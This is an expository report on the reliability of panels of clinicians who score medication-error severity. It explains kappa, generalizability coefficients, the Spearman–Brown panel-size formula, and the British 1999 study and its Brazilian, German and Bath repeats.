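# Reliability of multi-judge panels scoring the severity of medication errors

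## How a severity panel works and how agreement between judges is measured

A severity panel is a group of clinicians, usually pharmacists, physicians and nurses, who score how much harm a medication error could have done. A medication error is a failure in prescribing, preparing or giving a drug that harms a patient or could do so. Hospitals want these scores to separate dangerous errors from trivial ones, and researchers want them to test whether a new service or computer system prevents serious errors. Clinicians often disagree about the same error, so researchers average several scores. They use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, to work out how many scores the average needs. Reviewers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by acting on computer systems) face the same problem of disagreement when they judge a blocked action, which is a step that an agent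 tried to take but a safeguard stopped.

A staff member at a Brazilian university hospital offered a patient a 5 mg tablet prescribed for someone else. The tablet was warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. An observer recording errors on the ward stepped in before the patient took it. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2023) gave a description of the case to a physician, a nurse and two pharmacists, who scored its severity from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). Their mean score was above 7.

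A mean like that can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a pharmacist scores the error 5, a nurse 8 and a physician 9, for a mean of 7.3. The pharmacist reasons that one tablet barely changes clotting in most adults. The nurse imagines a patient fresh from surgery, and the physician imagines one who already takes another anti-clotting drug. A hospital relying on a single judge would have rated the error as moderate if it had asked the pharmacist, or nearly fatal if it had asked the physician.

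### Potential harm and actual harm

The three clinicians are judging potential harm, which is the harm they would expect the error to cause if it reached the patient. Nobody can check their judgments against actual harm, meaning harm that somebody observed, because nothing happened to the patient.

Assunção-Costa and colleagues say outcomes are often missing because researchers step in to protect patients and rarely follow them for long afterwards. Some studies have no outcomes at all. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* covers only errors that pharmacists had already caught, so the investigators had to rate each one as if it had reached the patient.

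Counting only actual harm would give a misleading picture of risk. Ranchon, Salles and colleagues (2011), in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, followed 6,607 chemotherapy prescriptions at a French hospital for a year and found 449 errors. Staff intercepted 436 of them. The other 13 did no damage, though two patients needed closer monitoring. If scored by actual harm, all 449 errors would score zero, and a prescription for 300 mg of vinorelbine instead of 30 mg would rank the same as a missing signature.

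Most errors that reach patients leave no visible injury. In *Developing a process to measure actual harm from medication errors in paediatric inpatients* (Mumford, Raban and Li, 2024), a panel reviewed 566 cases at a children's hospital and found actual harm in 89. Even when there is an outcome to examine, someone has to judge whether the error caused it. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, reviewers found signs of harm in the records of 21 out of 172 patients. They judged the link to the error certain in 4 patients, probable in 8 and possible in 9.

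Most of this report concerns a method for scoring potential harm that Dean and Barber (1999) presented in *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*. They designed it so that judges need no knowledge of outcomes. A judge here is anyone who scores cases, and a case is one error as described to the judges. Each judge reads a short description and gives a severity score from 0 (no effect) to 10 (death). The University of Bath's *Scoring medication errors using a new system*, a questionnaire built on the same scale, gives judges little information. The full description of one case is that a patient on 600 mg of lithium carbonate once a day received a single dose of 1,200 mg. The questionnaire includes no clinical history, and judges are instructed to think of a typical patient.

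Other research teams specify more of the scenario. For *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, researchers gave the judges each baby's weight and diagnosis, and told them to assume that the error reached the patient and happened only once. The physicians in Ranchon's study worked from the actual prescription charts and the patient's history. These choices matter for agreement because each judge fills in any missing details independently.

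The scale also doesn't specify how to score an error that has several possible consequences, as most do. In a worked example for a second scoring system, the Bath questionnaire assigns a failure to respond to very high levels of the antibiotic gentamicin a 25% chance of minor harm, 50% of moderate harm, 24.5% of major harm and 0.5% of catastrophe. A judge using the 0 to 10 scale would have to reduce those odds to a single number. One judge may score the most likely outcome and another may give more weight to the worst, so their scores will differ even if they agree on the medical facts.

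Studies differ less in what they do with the scores. *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence* (Kirwan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dublin in which four assessors each scored written cases without knowing which patients had received the new service. The researchers averaged the four scores and counted an error as clinically significant if the mean was 5 or more. By that rule, 86 of 432 patients left hospital with a clinically significant error. The trial's main result therefore depends on how reliable the mean of four assessors' scores is.

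### Kappa, and what it leaves out

The usual measure of agreement between two people who sort cases into categories is kappa. Suppose two judges each read 100 cases and say whether the error would have harmed the patient (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge B: harm | Judge B: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: harm | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Judge A: no harm | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

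They agree on 70 cases. Some of that is luck. Judge A says "harm" 60% of the time and judge B 50% of the time, so if both answered at random at those rates they would still agree on harm in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and on no harm in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance alone would give 50% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the judges actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

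A value of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. (When harm is rare, chance agreement climbs and kappa can come out low even though the judges seldom differ; the study of thirty physicians, further on, is a case in point.)

Ranchon and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement on the severity of intercepted chemotherapy errors. Two physicians from the relevant specialty independently sorted each prescription into one of seven categories, from no harm to possible death. Kappa was 0.75 for the 53 prescriptions in haematology, 0.51 for the 48 in oncology and 0.42 for the 37 in pneumology. They wrote that their system had averted "four to eight deaths", a range that comes entirely from disagreement between the physicians. Both physicians counted three possible deaths in haematology, but their counts were one and three in oncology, and zero and two in pneumology. The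 lower counts add up to four and the higher counts to eight.

The pneumology pair also shows that a single kappa, here 0.42, can combine two kinds of disagreement. One physician thought that 16 of the 37 prescriptions could have done some harm, and the other only 7. This gap suggests a difference in stringency, a judge's general tendency to score all cases higher or lower than other judges do. The two also disagreed about particular cases in the opposite direction, since the physician who saw less harm overall was the one who gave the two ratings of "death". Ordinary kappa also ignores the distance between categories, so "death" against "no harm" counts the same as a disagreement between neighbouring categories.

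Kappa's bigger limitation for a panel is that it doesn't account for averaging. It describes how well one judge's verdict can substitute for another's, but Kirwan and colleagues used the mean of four assessors. They needed to know how close that mean would come to the mean of four others. Estimating this from a table of paired verdicts requires working out how much of the disagreement averaging will remove.

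### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalizability theory starts from a simple model. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, a guide for medical teachers, write an exam score as an overall mean plus the student's competence plus the easiness of the question plus what they first call a fudge factor. For a severity panel the same sum reads:

score = overall mean + case effect + judge effect + remainder

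In the warfarin tablet example, if the overall mean of all scores is 4 and this case is 3 points worse than average, a very large pool of judges would give it 7 on average. The pharmacist is a lenient judge (−1) and also takes this case lightly (−1), so scores it 5. The nurse is neither strict nor lenient (0) but takes this case a little more seriously than most (+1), so scores it 8. The physician is strict (+1) and also worried by this case (+1), so scores it 9. The hospital wants to know the case effect, but each judge's general strictness and particular reaction to the case add error to the estimate.

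Part of the remainder comes from stable quirks in how judges score. For example, a given pharmacist may worry less than colleagues about bleeding and more about insulin. The rest comes from mood, haste and misreading. Bloch and Norman point out that nobody can separate the two parts when each judge scores each case only once. Repeat scoring can help. In *Validity and reliability of a method to estimate the potential harm*, Al Atassi, Chan and colleagues (2024) had their judges score ten of the cases again two weeks later.

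Across many cases and judges, each term has a variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. These variances are called variance components and are written Vc for cases, Vj for judges and Vr for the remainder. All the worked examples in this report use the same invented values, Vc = 6, Vj = 1 and Vr = 5 on the 0 to 10 scale. The total variance of a single score is then 12, and only half of it comes from differences between cases.

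To estimate the variance components, researchers need every judge to score every case, which statisticians call a crossed design. For example, ten judges might each score the same 50 cases. Researchers then estimate the components with a two-way analysis of variance.

1. Take each score, remove the average for its case and the average for its judge, and add back the overall mean. The variance of what is left, after a small correction for the averages already used up, estimates Vr. Here it is 5.
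2. Average the ten scores for each case. In the example the 50 case means have a variance of 6.5. Some of that is noise that averaging has not removed, namely Vr/10 = 0.5. Subtract it and Vc = 6.
3. Average the 50 scores from each judge. The ten judge means have a variance of 1.1, of which Vr/50 = 0.1 is noise. Subtract it and Vj = 1.

The third figure is much less certain than it looks because it is based on ten people. If stringency follows a bell curve, a 95% interval for Vj in this example runs from about 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers who estimate Vj from three or four judges learn very little about how much stringency varies across the profession.

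### The two coefficients and the standard error

Suppose now that a hospital averages n judges per case. The case effect is the same in all n scores, so averaging leaves it alone. The remainders differ from judge to judge and partly cancel, and their variance in the mean is Vr/n. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in panel means that reflects differences between cases, when only the ranking of cases matters:

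G = Vc / (Vc + Vr/n)

The formula leaves out Vj, the variance from differences in judges' strictness, because when the same judges score every case, a strict panel raises every score by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking is enough for a hospital deciding which of last month's errors to tackle first.

It isn't enough once somebody draws a line on the scale. Kirwan's cut-off at 5 is such a line, and Assunção-Costa and colleagues likewise called a mean below 3 minor and one above 7 severe. A strict panel then moves cases across the line, and stringency counts as error. The dependability coefficient, phi, includes it:

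phi = Vc / (Vc + (Vj + Vr)/n)

Phi is never larger than G. It is also the safer choice when different judges score different cases, even if only the ranking matters, because a case scored by strict judges will look worse than it is. Peeters (2021), in *Moving beyond Cronbach's Alpha and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a primer for pharmacy teachers, calls such arrangements nested and notes that they are very common in practice. A hospital creates a nested arrangement when it splits a long list of errors among several panels.

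Both coefficients are ratios. For a single case, a reader will often find the standard error more useful, because it is in points on the scale. It is the typical distance between the panel's mean and the mean that an unlimited pool of similar judges would give:

standard error = √((Vj + Vr)/n)

With the example components, the three quantities come out as follows.

| Judges | G | phi | Standard error (points) |
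|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Going from one judge to four halves the standard error. Halving it again would take sixteen.

Even with a phi of 0.80, a panel's mean can differ substantially from the unlimited pool's, as the last column shows. If the pool would score an error 6 and panel means scatter around 6 in a bell curve, a panel of four will score the error below Kirwan's cut-off of 5, and so miss it, about one time in five. A single judge will miss it about one time in three. To be 95% sure that a panel's mean lies within one point of the pool's, a hospital with these components would need about 24 judges. No study in this field uses close to that many for routine scoring, and the cost would be hard to justify.

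Stringency also affects a study's totals. When one panel of four scores a whole study, its average stringency shifts every case's score by the same amount, typically half a point here (the square root of Vj/4). In a trial, this shift affects both groups equally, so it has little effect on the comparison between them. But it changes the figure for how many patients had a significant error, so figures from two hospitals with different panels are not directly comparable.

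### Estimating the components and choosing n

This calculation has two parts. In the generalizability study, or G study, researchers collect a full grid of scores and estimate Vc, Vj and Vr. In the decision study, or D study, they put those components into the formulas with different values of n to see how large a panel they need, without collecting new data. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the two studies need not have the same number of judges. Thirty judges may take part in the G study so that a hospital can later use only four, which is roughly what Dean and Barber did in 1999.

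There is a shortcut when someone knows only a coefficient and not the components. Call the single-judge reliability r, which is G when n = 1:

r = Vc / (Vc + Vr)

Multiply the top and bottom of the formula for G by n, which gives G = nVc / (nVc + Vr). Then divide the top and bottom by Vc + Vr. The first term becomes nr, and Vr becomes 1 − r, so that:

G = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers have long used to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes when they add questions. With r = 0.545 and n = 4, it gives 2.18 / 2.64 = 0.83, as in the table. Solving it for r gives the inverse, which recovers the single-judge reliability from a panel's coefficient:

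r = G / (n − (n − 1)G)

The inverse is useful because papers often quote a coefficient without making clear whether it applies to one judge or to the whole panel. The study of newborns cited above gives 0.859 for a panel of five. By the inverse, each judge alone has a reliability of 0.55, so reading the panel's coefficient as a single judge's would overstate that judge's reliability. Brennan warns of the opposite mistake, in which people read a coefficient for one rater as if it described the average of two, and so underestimate the reliability of the average.

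Solved for n, the formula gives the panel size for any target G:

n = [G / (1 − G)] × [(1 − r) / r]

For a target reliability of 0.8, the first bracket is 4. The panel then needs two judges if a single judge's reliability is 0.7 (1.7 rounded up), four if it is 0.545 (3.3 rounded up), and six if it is 0.4.

Kappa fits into the same scheme. Bloch and Norman cite a 1973 proof that kappa and the intraclass correlation, the ratio of variances behind G and phi, are mathematically identical, and they analyse yes-or-no data within that scheme. In the small table of 100 cases, if "harm" is coded as 1 and "no harm" as 0, an analysis of variance on the 200 verdicts gives a phi of 0.40 for one judge, the same as kappa to two decimals. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts a phi of 0.73 for four such judges, provided that the panel reports the share of judges who voted "harm" rather than a majority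 verdict.

### The 0.8 convention

Most panel studies aim for a coefficient of 0.8, a convention with no special mathematical basis. Peeters gives 0.80 as an example of an acceptable threshold, and the newborn study treats it as the acceptable level. Bloch and Norman would like "well over 0.8" for high-stakes exams and find 0.6 to 0.7 typical where the aim is only feedback. At G = 0.8, differences between cases account for four times as much variance as the remaining noise. Whether that is enough depends on how the hospital will use the score.

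The same 0.8 can mean different things in different sets of cases, because Vc is in the numerator. Bloch and Norman give an extreme example in which every student scores nine out of ten, so agreement is total but reliability is zero because there are no differences to detect. If a hospital's errors were all of middling severity, so that Vc was 2 instead of 6, and the judges behaved exactly as before, G for four judges would drop from 0.83 to 0.62. The standard error would still be 1.22 points, but the hospital would need ten judges to reach a G of 0.8.

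A wide range of severity among the test cases raises G, which matters when a hospital borrows a panel size from a published study. Researchers who test a scoring method tend to pick cases across a wide range. The Bath questionnaire, for example, runs from one missed vitamin B tablet to a patient who kept receiving warfarin for three days after a blood test showed that it should stop. Brennan advises reporting the error variance alongside the coefficient, and always reporting the variance components, so that readers can redo the calculation for their own cases.

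### Errors that all judges share

All the formulas above assume that judges err independently. Averaging reduces independent errors because one judge's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. If every judge makes the same error about a case, averaging does not reduce it, however many judges there are.

G does not reveal mistakes that all the judges share. Such a mistake shifts every judge's score for a case in the same direction, and the analysis of variance cannot separate that shift from a real difference between cases, so it is counted in Vc. Suppose that the judges have all read the same alarming reports about certain drugs and overrate errors with them, and that 2 of the 6 units of case variance come from this habit, unrelated to true severity. G for four judges is still 0.83, but true severity accounts for only 4 / 7.25, or 0.55, of the variance in panel means. With an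 unlimited number of judges, that share would rise only to 0.67, while G would rise to 1.

The written description is a likely source of mistakes that all judges share. They usually read the same text about each error, so if it leaves out that the patient had failing kidneys, they all miss it. Similarly, Brennan points out that when all students in an exam do a single task, anything peculiar to that task is counted as true ability, so agreement between raters overstates the exam's reliability. A researcher could test for this by having two people write up each error separately, though this would double the judges' work.

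Judges who talk before they score also break the assumption. Their scores converge, and G rises whether or not the group has moved towards the right answer. Brennan raises a similar concern about exam boards that use an extra rater to settle disagreements, since the final ratings will look reliable even if the first ratings swayed the extra rater.

The only direct way to check a panel's scores is to compare them with cases where the outcome is known. Al Atassi and colleagues included 15 such cases among the 50 errors they gave their judges.

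## The British study of 1999 and its repeats

Al Atassi and colleagues followed Dean and Barber's 1999 design. Dean and Barber gave descriptions of 50 medication errors to 30 health professionals from four UK hospitals, who scored each one from 0 to 10. Dean and Barber knew what had happened to the patient in 16 of the errors, so they could compare those scores with real outcomes. The judges also scored ten of the errors a second time, which showed how consistent each judge was.

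### Two models for one set of scores

A severity score can depend on the case, the judge, the judge's profession and the day of scoring. Ideally, every judge would score every case twice so that researchers could estimate all four effects together, but Dean and Barber had second scores for only ten cases. They therefore fitted two smaller models, leaving out profession in the one for the ten repeated cases and the day of scoring in the one for all 50 cases.

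With repeat scores, researchers can separate the stable part of the remainder from the passing part. The split matters to a hospital that could either recruit more judges or ask the same ones again. Take the example components, and suppose that 3 of the 5 units of remainder are stable and 2 are passing. If one judge scores each case twice and the hospital averages the two scores, the passing part halves but the stable part remains whole:

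G = 6 / (6 + 3 + 2/2) = 0.60

Two judges who score once each produce the same number of scores, and averaging halves both parts:

G = 6 / (6 + 5/2) = 0.71

With a single judge, G would not exceed 6/9, or 0.67, however many times that judge scored the cases. Dean and Barber calculated coefficients for various numbers of judges and occasions, and recommended that each judge score each case once.

But ten cases are very few for estimating how much cases differ. With the example components, 30 judges and normally distributed severity, the uncertainty range for a four-judge panel's G is about 0.69 to 0.94 with ten cases and 0.77 to 0.88 with 50.

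Using all 50 cases, Dean and Barber could also allow for the judges' profession, which matters if members of a profession react alike to particular cases. Suppose that 1 of the 5 units of remainder is shared within a profession and the other 4 vary between individuals. A panel of four pharmacists averages away most of the individual part but keeps the shared part. If its scores are meant to represent the view of all the professions together, its G is 6 / (6 + 1 + 4/4) = 0.75. A panel of two pharmacists, a physician and a nurse would reach 0.81.

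### What "at least four judges" implies about one judge

Dean and Barber treated a G of 0.8 as acceptable and concluded that at least four judges would have to score each case to exceed it. From that one result a reader can recover the approximate reliability of a single judge. Four judges were enough, so G for four is above 0.8, and the inverse Spearman–Brown formula gives

r > 0.8 / (4 − 3 × 0.8) = 0.50

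Three judges were not enough, so G for three is at most 0.8:

r ≤ 0.8 / (3 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.57

A single judge's reliability on this scale was therefore between about 0.50 and 0.57, though the range is approximate if the judges' professions differ, because the formula treats judges as interchangeable. If one clinician scores a list of errors alone, close to half of the variance in the scores comes from that clinician's own reactions and momentary variation, not counting how strict the clinician is overall.

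In their abstract, Dean and Barber attribute most of the variance to differences between cases but give no percentage. If "most" means more than half of the total, Vc is larger than Vj and Vr together. The dependability coefficient phi for four judges is then also above 0.8, so a panel of four is reliable enough by the usual convention, even for a study that counts cases above a cut-off. The variance from judges' stringency, Vj, would also be less than a quarter of Vc, because a single-judge reliability of 0.57 or less means that Vr is at least three quarters of Vc. In the example components, where Vc is 6, Vj would be under 1.5. If Dean and Barber meant only that cases were the largest single source of variance, neither conclusion follows.

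### The figure of 0.859 for five judges

*Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a Malaysian study, gives a more exact figure, a coefficient of 0.859 for "at least five judges". The sentence containing this figure has no reference, but the statements before and after it cite Dean and Barber.

The Malaysian researchers probably didn't measure the 0.859 coefficient for five judges themselves. Their own panel had six members (three neonatologists, a paediatrician, a clinical pharmacist and a senior nurse), so a coefficient from their data would most naturally describe six judges. Dean and Barber did calculate coefficients for a range of panel sizes, and 0.859 fits their published result. If four judges are the minimum for 0.8, the coefficient for five has to lie between 0.83 and 0.87. A coefficient of 0.859 for five judges corresponds to a single-judge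 reliability of 0.55, which gives 0.785 for three judges and 0.83 for four, so three fall just short of 0.8 and four exceed it, as Dean and Barber reported.

The number therefore most likely comes from one of Dean and Barber's calculated values, though the fit alone does not prove this. It is best treated as a prediction for five judges like those in the British study, and it does not measure how well neonatologists agree on errors in newborns.

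Later researchers have also quoted the recommended panel size differently. The Malaysian team cites a minimum of four. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes the method as using "four to five experts", and its five judges were two paediatric intensivists, an anaesthetist, a critical care nurse and a pharmacist. If a single judge's reliability falls within the range found in the British study, adding a fifth judge raises G by only about 0.03.

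### Germany, Brazil and Bath

Taxis, Dean and Barber (2002) repeated the study in Germany, asking ten doctors, ten nurses and ten pharmacists to score 49 cases (*The validation of an existing method of scoring the severity*). Assunção-Costa and colleagues cite the British and German studies as evidence that the scale is highly reliable and valid.

The Brazilian repeat follows the original most closely. For *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, Franklin, Assunção-Costa and colleagues (2023) invited 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to score 50 cases, 16 of them with known outcomes, and to score ten of the 50 twice. They examined the effects of occasion, judge and profession, and the interactions among them, and found that at least three judges were needed to reach a generalizability coefficient (G) of 0.8.

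For the repeated cases, the researchers also used a Bland–Altman analysis, which plots the difference between a judge's two scores against their average. In all three professions, the differences were spread evenly above and below the mean difference. However, a judge who scored half the cases three points higher the second time and the other half three points lower would also produce an even spread. The width of the scatter would show how repeatable the scores are. There is some reason to check it, because Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, found that ratings changed when 40 hospital staff rated nine errors on two occasions. Their study used a different scale, that of the national reporting system for England and Wales.

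At Bath, Al Atassi and colleagues had 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists score 50 errors on the old scale and on a new one. They also found that both scales needed at least three judges for reliable scores. The results from Britain, Brazil and Bath convert into single-judge reliability as follows.

| Study | Design | Minimum judges for a G of 0.8 | Implied single-judge reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
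| Dean and Barber, UK | 30 judges, 50 cases, 16 known outcomes, 10 cases scored twice | 4 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Franklin and colleagues, Brazil | 30 judges invited, 50 cases, 16 known outcomes, 10 cases scored twice | 3 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Al Atassi and colleagues, Bath | 30 judges, 50 cases, 15 known outcomes, 10 cases scored twice | 3 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

The move from four judges to three may reflect very little improvement. The ranges meet at 0.57, so the British judges could have been at 0.565 and the Brazilian judges at 0.575, and rounding up to whole judges would still have produced different recommendations. At the other extreme, the true values could be 0.50 and 0.67, which would be a real difference between the groups.

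The recommended number of judges can also change by one because of chance in which cases are drawn. With the example components, the right answer is four judges, but sampling error in a study of 50 cases can give any answer from three to five. This could explain a gap between two studies that used different cases, but not the gap between Britain and Brazil if the cases were identical.

Across the range in the table, three judges would give a G of 0.75 to 0.86, and four would give 0.80 to 0.89. Four is the safer choice for a hospital, because the panel would reach the target even if its judges had the lowest reliability consistent with the British result.

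### Does it help to ask for probabilities?

The new Bath scale was an attempt to deal with errors that have several possible consequences. Judges divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers turned the percentages into a risk score from 0 to 10. To see how such a score works, suppose that the five levels are worth 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points (these weights are invented). The Bath questionnaire's gentamicin example would then score

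0.25 × 2.5 + 0.50 × 5 + 0.245 × 7.5 + 0.005 × 10 = 5.0

Judges using the risk score no longer have to decide for themselves whether to score the most likely outcome or the worst one. If that decision had caused much of the disagreement, the risk score should have needed fewer judges than the old scale, but both needed at least three. Judges seem to disagree mainly about what the error would do to the patient, and the answer format makes little difference.

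The mean scores from the two scales were almost interchangeable, with an R squared of 0.99. (R squared is the share of variation in one set of scores that the other set predicts.) This is suspiciously high, because even a mean of 30 judges contains some noise. With the single-judge reliability in the table, two unconnected sets of 30 judges would produce an R squared of at most about 0.97. The agreement is presumably higher because the same people used both scales. In the University of Bath questionnaire, each error appears on a page with the 0 to 10 scale above the percentages. A judge who had just scored a missed dose of enalapril, a blood pressure drug, as 1 would be unlikely to give it a large chance of major harm.

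The side-by-side layout also weakens the finding that the risk score was no more reliable, since judges may have let their first answer influence their second. A better test would give each scale to a separate group of judges, or have the same judges use the two scales a few weeks apart.

Al Atassi and colleagues found that 59% of the judges preferred the risk score, but with about 30 people answering, that is compatible with an even split. The judges did not rate the two scales significantly differently for realism or ease of use. They took 49 minutes on average to judge all 50 errors on both scales, or about a minute per error, and at most 0.7% of the data was missing. Since the risk score was no more reliable than a single number from 0 to 10, a hospital that only needs a ranking has little reason to collect five percentages per error. The percentages could still be useful if the hospital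 wants to know which errors carry a small chance of death, which a single score does not show.

### Checking scores against known outcomes

The cases with known outcomes provide a partial check for mistakes that all the judges share. If errors that did serious harm receive high mean scores and errors that did little receive low ones, the scores reflect real differences in severity.

The panels' scores agreed with the actual outcomes in the British, Brazilian and Bath studies. The Malaysian researchers say Dean and Barber found a clear relationship between potential and actual harm. Franklin and colleagues describe the Brazilian scores as "largely in line" with the 16 outcomes. The Bath study had the clearest result. On both scales, mean scores rose with the severity of the outcome, and the score ranges of the outcome categories did not overlap. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because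 if the 15 cases had fallen into three groups of five, random scores would put the groups in perfect order about once in 757,000 attempts.

But a panel of four can put errors in the wrong order even when the means of 30 judges are in perfect order. Two errors from neighbouring outcome categories might have mean scores 1.5 points apart across an unlimited pool of judges. With the example components, a panel of 30 would put them in the wrong order about once in 200 times, and a panel of four about once in six.

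The check also tests only the order of the scores, not their level. If clinicians everywhere scored every error two points too high, the outcome categories would still separate cleanly. A hospital that counts errors with a mean score of 5 or more would then include many that should score 3, and comparing scores with the known cases would not reveal this. To test the level, researchers would have to decide in advance what score each outcome deserves, which requires value judgments such as how many points an extra week in hospital is worth.

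Each recorded outcome is also only one of the consequences that the error could have had. Suppose an error kills one patient in 50 and leaves the others unharmed. The record for a single patient will almost always show no harm, so a panel that scored the error 4 would appear to have overrated it, even though it had weighed the risk sensibly. Fifteen or 16 outcomes, one for each error, cannot show whether judges score such errors well. Hospitals most need panels for these errors, because their own records will rarely include a case of serious harm.

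Franklin and colleagues describe their 16 cases as having "known harmful outcomes". If none of the 16 was harmless, the check can show that judges recognise dangerous errors and can rank them, but not how often they raise false alarms over errors that would have hurt nobody. False alarms are a particular worry for intercepted errors, most of which might have caused no injury. The case writer's hindsight could also help the judges. Someone writing up an error that caused harm knows which detail mattered and is likely to include it, while the write-up of an ordinary intercepted error may leave out the equivalent detail. If so, judges would do better on the test cases than on routine ones.

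### How independent the repeats are

The four studies, from three countries, have a lot in common, so they provide weaker support than their number suggests. In the protocol for the Brazilian study, which Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2022) published under the same title, the researchers planned to take their 50 cases from the original British study. Bryony Dean, the first author in 1999, co-authored the German study and, as Bryony Dean Franklin, the Brazilian one. Barber also co-authored the German study. The Bath study shares no authors with the others, but it used the same scale, the same number of judges and almost the same mixture of cases.

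The shared authors are a smaller concern than the shared cases, because calculating G from a grid of scores leaves little room for a researcher's hopes to influence the result, and someone who knows the method is less likely to misapply it. The Brazilian judges scored the British cases, so the comparison does isolate the effect of the judges. More than 20 years later, the Brazilian clinicians agreed with one another about as well as the British had, or slightly better. This is good evidence that Vr, the disagreement within the panel, is not peculiar to British hospitals.

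The Brazilian study provides no evidence about Vc because it reused the range of severity that Dean and Barber had chosen. If that range was wider than on an ordinary ward, both studies' recommended number of judges would be too low for the ward, and their agreement would hide the problem. The validity check has the same limitation because new judges scored the same 16 outcomes.

The Bath study's 15 known outcomes would roughly double the evidence if its cases were new, but would add far less if many came from the British list. Anyone with the British cases can check for overlap, because the study's archive, Al Atassi, Chan and colleagues (2024), *Dataset for "Validity and reliability of a method"*, includes an open file with the wording of every error. The archive also holds the individual scores, which are available only to bona fide researchers on request. With those scores, a researcher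 could estimate Vc, Vj and Vr directly and replace the ranges in the table with actual values. Repeating the calculation without the most extreme cases would then show how much the recommendation of three judges depends on them.

A hospital could also answer the question for its own wards by having ten clinicians score 50 consecutive errors. This would take them about eight hours combined at the pace seen in Bath.

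## Four judges and 203 real errors in a Brazilian hospital

*Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* (Assunção-Costa, de Sousa and colleagues, 2022) came close to running that test, with four judges instead of ten and errors from the wards of a hospital in Salvador. Two pharmacists watched nursing technicians prepare and give drugs on two wards, day and night, for 15 days. They told the staff that the study was about drug distribution, without mentioning errors. After each round they compared what they had seen with the prescriptions. Of 561 doses, 203 had at least one error. The most common error was wrong technique (87 errors), usually an injection given at the wrong speed, followed by wrong time (62), wrong dose (27) and omission (25).

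Nobody picked these errors for their severity, so they show how the method performs on errors that actually occur on a ward. For the severity study, one researcher sorted the 203 errors by type and similarity into 67 cases, and the principal investigator checked the grouping. A physician, a nurse and two pharmacists then scored the 67 cases, and each of the other 136 errors received the score of the case it resembled. The acknowledgements in Assunção-Costa and colleagues' paper show that one judge had co-authored the ward study and that another was apparently the hospital's risk manager. These two may have known things about the wards that the descriptions left out, which could make their scores more accurate but also more alike.

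Scoring was quick, averaging 45 seconds a case and ranging from 36 to 56 seconds between judges. The two pharmacists took 40 and 52 minutes in total, the physician 48 and the nurse 62. The judges in the study by Al Atassi and colleagues needed about a minute a case, but they scored on two scales. Neither figure includes the time spent writing up the cases.

Of the 203 errors, 18 (8.8%) were minor, 168 (82.8%) moderate and 17 (8.4%) severe, based on the panel's mean scores. The overall mean was 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the mean scores for individual errors ranged from 2.6 to 7.7.

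### A narrow spread of severity

The case means cover only half of the scale, and the cases differ less from one another than those used to test the method. This restricted range lowers G.

Assunção-Costa and colleagues report no G for their panel, but their standard deviation limits what it could have been. The variance of the case means is 1.2², or 1.44. Part of it comes from real differences between cases and part from noise that averaging four scores has not removed. Stringency plays no role, because the same four people scored everything. So

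Vc + Vr/4 = 1.44, and G = Vc / 1.44

For G to reach 0.8, the noise term Vr/4 can be at most a fifth of 1.44, or 0.288. Vr can then be at most 1.15, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for one judge. At that limit, two equally strict judges would differ by about 1.2 points on a typical case. The table shows what happens if they differ by more.

| One judge's noise (standard deviation, points) | Vr | Vc | G for four judges | Judges needed for a G of 0.8 |
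|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 37 |

Half a point of extra noise per judge lowers the panel's reliability from adequate to well below the conventional threshold. If Vr were 5, as in the example components, G would be 0.13.

The Brazilian validation study gives a rough idea of which row is closest to the truth. Franklin and colleagues found that three judges were enough for a G of 0.8, which means that Vr was between half and three quarters of Vc in their 50 cases. If the true severities of those cases had a standard deviation of 2 points, Vc was 4 and Vr was between 2 and 3. Judges with that much noise would give the ward panel a G of 0.48 to 0.65. The ward panel would reach 0.8 only if the standard deviation of the validation cases was about 1.5 points or less. That seems low for a list that deliberately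 included errors known to have harmed patients, so the ward panel's G was probably below 0.8. This assumes that judges are about as noisy on ward errors as on validation cases, which nobody has checked.

Assunção-Costa and colleagues also do not specify whether the standard deviation of 1.2 describes the 67 cases or all 203 errors, in which common cases count several times. The limit on Vr is 0.8 times the variance of the case means, so if the 67 cases alone had a standard deviation of 1.4, Vr could be as high as 1.57. The panel could meet that limit slightly more easily. The four judges' separate scores for the 67 cases would resolve the uncertainty, since the analysis of variance needs nothing else.

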